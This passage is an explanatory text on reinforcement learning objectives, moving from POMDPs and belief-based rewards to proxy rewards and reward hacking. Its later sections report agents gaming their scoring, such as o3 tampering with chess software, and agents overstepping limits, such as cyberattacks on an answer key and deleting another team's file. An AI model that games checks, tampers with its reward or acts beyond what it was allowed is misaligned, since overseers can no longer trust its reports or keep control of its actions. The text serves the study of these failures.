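A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state prevented more damage in the second and fourth tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, an agent with that penalty usually earned nothing. The auxiliary-reward method therefore seems most useful in worlds that change by themselves. Its penalty still needs a suitable weight, because the agent stopped moving when the penalty was too large.

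### Finding out whether a bridge is safe

A goal can also concern what an agent knows. A robot that has to find out whether a bridge is safe succeeds by gaining information, without changing the bridge. The standard model for problems with hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends an MDP with a set of observations and the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o when action a leads to state s′. The agent sees the observations but not the states.

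The agent's belief state b gives a probability b(s) for each state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over the old states s and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so a POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs.

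Suppose the bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each inspection gives the right answer 80% of the time. One favourable result raises the probability that the bridge is safe to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. Suppose also that the robot's reward depends only on the world, and is x if the bridge is safe and y if it isn't. Before an inspection, the robot's expected reward is ½x + ½y. Afterwards it is either 0.8x + 0.2y or 0.2x + 0.8y, with equal probability, and these also average ½x + ½y. Knowing more doesn't raise the expected reward by itself, so the robot won't inspect the bridge if doing so carries any penalty.

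Information does raise the robot's expected reward if the robot can use it. Suppose crossing a safe bridge earns 10, crossing an unsafe one earns −20, and a detour earns 2. Without an inspection, the robot should take the detour. After a favourable result, crossing has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and after an unfavourable one the robot still takes the detour. The average is 3, which is 1 more than the detour alone, so the inspection is worth 1. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) explain in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* that in a standard POMDP, information has value only through its effect on later reward. This is the right way to value information for a robot that has to cross the river, but not for one that surveys bridges for other people.

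In 2010, Araya and others proposed the ρ-POMDP, in which the reward can depend on the belief. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) gives a general form with two parts, one for the belief and one for the expected reward from the world. With entropy H as the measure of uncertainty, this becomes

ρ(b, a) = −H(b) + α · Σ b(s) · R(s, a),

where α sets the balance between knowledge and other aims. In the bridge example, the entropy is 0.69 before any inspection and 0.50 after one. A second inspection would reduce it by another 0.13 on average. If the robot earns the reduction in entropy and pays 0.15 per inspection, it inspects once and stops.

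Designers usually set the weight on information relative to preferences by hand for each task. Cooper and Velasquez instead use active inference, a theory that measures both in the same logarithmic units, so the weight on information is always 1. But the designer still has to decide how strong the preferences are in those units, so the balance still seems to depend on the designer's choice.

Some goals about knowledge need only an ordinary reward, if the robot also has to report what it finds. Suppose it reports a probability q that the bridge is safe, and receives log q if the bridge is safe and log(1 − q) if it isn't. The robot does best to report its true belief, and its expected reward is then −H(b). But someone has to know the answer to give the reward. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real bridge, needing to know the answer may defeat the purpose of sending the robot.

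A reward for reports also has an advantage when the robot's model is wrong. Suppose the sensor is no better than a coin toss, but its accuracy in the robot's model is 99%. One reading then reduces the belief's entropy by 0.64, so a belief-based reward is high even though the robot has learned nothing. With the reward for reports, the robot's average score falls from −0.69 to −2.31.

Rewarding an agent for what it reports can't express a goal of not knowing something. A hospital might want a care robot to do its rounds without learning which patients have a certain illness. If rewards depend only on the world and the robot's actions, free information never lowers the best expected return, because the robot can always ignore it. A reward on beliefs, as in a ρ-POMDP, can penalise certainty directly. Many planning methods for ρ-POMDPs need the reward to be convex or to vary smoothly with the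 belief, but *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) describes a tree search intended for any belief-dependent reward. In the paper's experiments, this search did better than planning only for the immediate gain.

### Supplying the missing facts

A designer who knows the building could write the right reward for it, but Skalse and Abate object that this would require listing by hand every state from which the robot can return. The objection is weaker if a model exists, because a program can find those states by searching backwards from the start. Traditional planners already have a model, so a modal goal takes them only slightly more work than an ordinary one.

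The designer could instead add a fact to the state that records whether the door locks. A single Markov reward then works in both buildings, with −1 for being in a workshop whose door has locked and 1 otherwise. But the designer has to anticipate every way of getting stuck, and the robot has to be able to detect each one. If it can't see the lock, the problem is a POMDP, and the robot may first have to find out whether the door locks.

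Without a model, the agent can learn the missing facts. Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm that learns the value of an auxiliary goal, such as getting back to the start, while it learns the main task. The reward for each step depends on the current estimate of that value. In their example, the task reward is multiplied by a number that falls to 0 when the agent cannot return. This works if task rewards are positive, but if each step gives −1, a robot could avoid the −1 by getting trapped. Skalse and Abate have not tested the algorithm, but Turner and colleagues proved in 2019 that Q-learning converges with a penalty of their own, even though the agent learns that penalty as it goes.

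The designer can then still specify the goal once, as a formula from which the agent computes a different reward in each environment. Such a formula also combines with new knowledge, which Abel and Ho consider a hallmark of goals. A runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Similarly, a robot will lower its reward for going through a door after learning that the door locks.

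The designer loses the simple arrangement in which the agent needs no model and only has to receive its reward. The reward now depends on estimates that may be wrong or hard to compute. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so 10,000 states make 100 million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect simulator to compute the baseline. Some estimates are easier to compute. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a method that learns which actions are reversible from the order of observations. For instance, a broken vase is observed after an intact one, never before.

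The more serious difficulty is that a robot may have to break the instruction to learn how to follow it. If it knows nothing about the door, it can only discover that there is no way back by going in. The learning agents in the 2019 grid worlds explored at random for 4,000 episodes, and resetting the world undid each mistake. A robot in a real building has no such reset, so it needs a simulator, a map or experience with similar doors before it enters.

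## When the written reward is not the goal

In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a reinforcement learning agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted it to complete laps as quickly as possible, but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, without completing the lap (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*).

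Unlike many of the goals in the preceding sections, this one has a simple faithful reward, −1 per step until the boat finishes. The designers used a different reward, which researchers call a proxy reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high proxy return in a way the designer didn't want.

Designers use proxies partly because faithful rewards are often sparse. An untrained boat seldom finishes a lap, but it soon hits a target. Suppose a lap takes 100 steps and the boat hits a target worth 1 point every five steps. With γ = 0.99, a boat that finishes has a return of 12.4. A boat that circles forever among reappearing targets, hitting one every five steps, has a return of 19.6. Circling gives a higher return than finishing even if the boat hits a target only once every seven steps, because finishing ends the run.

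A bonus for finishing would correct this if it exceeded 19.4 points. But if the boat found a tighter circle with a target every two steps, the bonus would have to be about 101 points. The designer would need to know the best circle on the course to set the bonus.

### A reward for being on the way

Marklund and colleagues show that even a small error in the reward can ruin the result. Their example has three states, and we can picture it as a robot prospecting for gold.

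| State | True reward | If the robot moves on | If it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0 | It starts digging with probability ε, and otherwise keeps searching | It keeps searching |
| Digging | −1 | It reaches the gold | It keeps digging |
| Gold | M | It goes back to searching | It goes back to searching |

Gold is the terminal goal, meaning that it is wanted for its own sake, and digging is an instrumental goal, a means to that end. The measure of a policy is its long-run average reward. The best policy always moves on, which gives an average of

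ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

With ε = 0.01 and M = 200, a round takes an average of 100 steps of searching, plus one of digging and one at the gold. The total reward is 199 over 102 steps, or 1.95 per step. The worst policy starts digging and never stops, so its average reward is −1 per step.

Suppose the designer writes a proxy reward that matches the true reward except that digging earns M/20, which is 10 here. Always moving on averages 210/102 ≈ 2.06 in proxy reward, while digging forever averages 10. The robot therefore digs forever and earns the lowest possible average true reward.

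Any digging reward above 200/101 ≈ 1.98 has this effect, even though that threshold is less than 1% of the reward for gold, because the robot can collect the digging reward at every step but can reach the gold only about once in 102 steps. The same proxy would do no harm if searching were quick. With a digging reward of M/20, staying is best only if ε is below 1/19, which means a search takes more than 19 steps on average.

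The paper's main theorem concerns proxies that confuse a state's reward with its value. In this setting, the value V\*(s) is the extra total reward that an agent collects by starting in s and acting optimally, compared with earning its long-run average at every step. If we set the value of searching to 0, digging has a value of 195.1 and gold 198.0. The two are close because gold comes straight after digging. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from rescaling and adding a constant,

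r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*.

With β = 0.02, the proxy reward for digging is 2.92, so the robot again digs forever. In this example, any β above about 0.015 has the same effect.

The theorem applies to any minimum degree of conflation β₀ above 0. If ε is small enough and M is large enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof assumes that ε < β₀/3 and M > 9/β₀², so for β₀ = 0.02, ε must be below 0.0067 and M above 22,500. These bounds are stricter than necessary, since the robot already fails at ε = 0.01 and M = 200.

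Each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in the three states. The possible points form a triangle with one corner for endless searching, one for endless digging and one for always moving on. The triangle is very flat because no policy can spend even 1% of its time at the gold. The true reward points almost at a right angle to the long side, towards the corner for always moving on. If the proxy tilts slightly towards digging, the digging corner becomes the farthest point in the proxy's direction, so endless digging maximises the proxy.

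### How value gets into a reward

A designer who writes a reward for progress by hand can easily reward something other than the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle towards its destination but did not penalise it for steering away, and it learned to ride in circles. The same error can occur when a program learns the reward from people's choices.

In the usual method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the program fits a reward by assuming that they tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. But if one clip ends with the robot digging and the other ends with it searching, a person will probably choose the first, because gold comes next. Marklund and colleagues model such choices by adding the value of each clip's last state to the rewards within the clip.

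They prove that if each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward converges to V\* plus a constant. This is complete conflation, with β = 1. In the prospecting example, maximising the learned reward then gives the worst possible result for every ε below 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²).

At ε = 0.01, the gold only has to be worth more than about 1.01. Longer clips lead to a mixture of reward and value.

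Something similar happened in a 2018 study of Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The trained agent stayed on the top rung, because the learned reward was high for being close to success.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues don't expect real learned rewards to fit their formula exactly. But they identify two warning signs that a designer can look for in any environment. One is a high-reward state that the agent can't revisit often. The other is a low-reward state where the agent can linger and that leads to high rewards.

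Potential-based shaping gives the learner the same hint without the danger, because it rewards changes in potential instead of states. With V\* as the potential, the robot gets an extra 195.1 once when it starts to dig and nothing extra for continuing. A robot that digs forever still averages −1, and one that always moves on still averages 1.95.

### Proxies that never contradict the goal

A designer might hope for a proxy that leaves out some details of the true reward but never contradicts it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this idea exact. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

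J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and unhackable if there are none. With an unhackable proxy, a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return. This is weaker than requiring the same ranking of policies, because one reward may rank two policies equally when the other doesn't.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. In the first version, it either cleans a room or leaves it alone, with no randomness.

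| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Can the proxy mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above the kitchen, worth 3 |

Leaving out the kitchen is safe in the first row, but leaving out the bedroom as well is not. Treating all rooms as equal is safe in the third row, but not once the kitchen becomes a little more important. It is hard to guess from the rewards alone which simplifications will work.

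Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. In the first row, suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, with a return of 0.5 against 0, but its true return is lower, at 0.5 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Allowing ties therefore gains the designer almost nothing, because a useful proxy that can never mislead must still rank every pair of policies as the true reward does.

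The reason is again that return is linear in the occupancy measure. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, and each reward is a direction in which the return rises. From a policy that gives every action some probability, small changes can move the point in any direction within the space of possible occupancies. If two rewards point in different directions within that space, some of these changes raise one return and lower the other. For rewards 10 degrees apart, one direction in 18 does this. The fraction shrinks with the angle but reaches zero only when the rewards point the same way.

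Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has some non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards. There are gaps between the policies in a finite set, so a proxy can point in a slightly different direction from the true reward without reversing the order of any two policies. The deterministic policies of a finite MDP are a finite set, which is why two of the proxies for the cleaning robot were safe. Some infinite sets of policies also allow non-trivial unhackable pairs. Considering only policies whose proxy return is close to the maximum doesn't help, because they still include a small region in which a policy can move in every direction.

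These restrictions help little when training a neural network, because many training methods adjust action probabilities gradually and so pass through stochastic policies. However, the definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if it misranks only two nearly equal policies that no learner would produce. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open when a hackable proxy is approximately safe or safe under limited optimisation.

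The theorem therefore shows that almost no proxy comes with a guarantee, and only experiments can show how often proxies do harm. In a 2022 study that Skalse and colleagues describe, Pan and others wrote proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some experiments of this kind, the true return at first rose with the proxy return, then collapsed while the proxy return kept rising, so a check early in training would have found nothing wrong.

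### How often current systems exploit their scoring

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models that work as agents. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for the true goal, which is working code.

The rules of chess define a win exactly, but a computer has to keep track of the game, and the reward matches the goal only if the player can't alter that record. In 2025, Palisade Research had models play Stockfish and told them to win. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's software in 88% of runs and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted this in 36% of 123 runs. AlphaZero couldn't have done the same, because its only actions were legal moves.

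Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The rules specify what the model may attack, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside them as cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. AISI used another language model to look for such actions and tested this monitor on cases that people had identified. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. The rate didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that it depends heavily on how developers train a model.

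In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

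| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

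Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Models from the same developer also differ widely, so high cheating rates don't seem to be an inevitable result of current training.

An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, even though such agents rarely cheated alone. Rejecting the cheat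 only partly prevented this, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents now shown an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

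These percentages aren't comparable across studies, because the studies use different tasks and definitions of cheating. Some tests also gave models an unusually strong incentive to cheat. For example, Stockfish was too strong for them to beat fairly, so they could win only by cheating. Gray Swan's figures are probably a better guide to ordinary work. All these studies examine behaviour after training, so they show that agents exploit scoring but not which training reward, if any, taught them to.

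### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Alex Turner, who worked on the side-effect penalties described in the previous section, argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents that mainly care about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner's argument counts against the natural description of the boat as trying to get points.

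The argument depends on what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, a simple method of the kind that Turner has in mind, a neural network with parameters θ gives the probability π(a | s) of each action. After a run, the algorithm changes the parameters for each action that the agent took by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s),

where G is the return that followed the action and α is a small positive number. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. A high return therefore makes the agent more likely to act the same way in similar situations. Reward affects the size of the update, but the network never has to represent it or predict it.

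Turner gives the example of an agent whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the agent to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the agent later finds out how the button works, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to press it.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in training is always the only red object, training also selects for agents that reach red objects. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest return, but they assume that it tries every action often enough. A real agent can't try everything, and one that did might destroy itself.

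A later note restricts the essay to methods that learn a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Turner also concedes that some people do care about reward for its own sake. At the time of writing, Turner had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

Critics reply that an agent does seek reward if it plans by searching for it. As AlphaZero's search grows, for example, it reaches more final positions, whose rewards it knows exactly, and errors in the network matter less. Go programs that search this way only for wins give up territory to make victory more certain when they are ahead, and take large risks when they are behind.

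The counterargument is that the search usually stops long before the end of the game and relies on what the network has learned. Steven Byrnes makes a similar distinction in *Reward Function Design*. Many planning agents judge a plan by a learned value function, and training moves that function towards the true reward only in situations like those the agent has experienced. Someone may refuse an addictive drug that would be highly rewarding, because they have learned to judge the plan negatively. The reward would change that judgement if they took the drug, but they never do. For other plans, such as editing the reward function, correcting the judgement afterwards is too late.

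Both sides seem right about some systems. Value iteration with an exact model maximises the written reward by construction, so it is accurate to call that reward the planner's goal. A policy trained without search may have learned only habits that used to earn reward. AlphaZero is closer to the planner, since it can simulate any line of play and has only a few possible results to predict. Neither description is obviously correct for a language model that reasons about its actions, and experiments are needed to settle the question.

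Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model changes its behaviour when it comes to believe that something else earns reward. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user, wants ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The measure is

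share of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − share when the grader rewards loops.

A model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points, one that ignores both authorities scores 0, and one that always follows the other authority scores −100.

The researchers applied this test to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The score tended to rise as reinforcement learning went on, while similar scores for pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader stayed near zero. In two honesty tests, the late version's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. As a check, they tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its scoring. It scored 86, compared with 33 for the original model.

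In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 environments whose scoring they knew it could exploit. In simulated tests, the trained model carried out cyberattacks to obtain an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward. It never made such attacks before this training. The trained model appeared well behaved when no clear grader was present and misbehaviour brought no reward. The researchers conclude that it seeks reward within the current episode, and they found no sign that it seeks reward beyond that.

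This is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning never produces reward seekers. It is weaker evidence about how common they are, because Qi and colleagues deliberately kept environments that developers normally try to repair. The o3 results come from an ordinary training run, but a model that prefers to do what the grader wants doesn't necessarily want reward itself. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might follow the grader to protect some other aim, and that their test can't distinguish these motives. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied o3's reasoning rejects the description of the model as just a seeker of reward within the episode and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

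### Reading a reward function as a goal

Even if Turner is right, a badly written reward can still do harm. Hitting targets earned the boat points, so training strengthened circling whether or not scoring points became the boat's goal. But his argument does change how much a designer can infer from the reward about an agent's behaviour in new situations.

Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. On the training levels, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end give every policy nearly the same return, so no amount of training there could reliably teach the agent one goal and not the other. The designer wrote a reward for the coin, but that does not determine which goal the agent learns. In this case, a simple remedy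 is to train on levels with the coin in different places.

The same remedy is harder to apply when the alternative goal is to satisfy the grader. An agent that wants to do the task and one that wants a high score behave differently only where the grader is wrong, and there the agent that wants a high score gets more reward. More training with the same grader can therefore never favour the agent that wants to do the task. The designer has to improve the grader or find out what the agent is pursuing without relying on its return, for example by changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards and seeing whether its behaviour changes.
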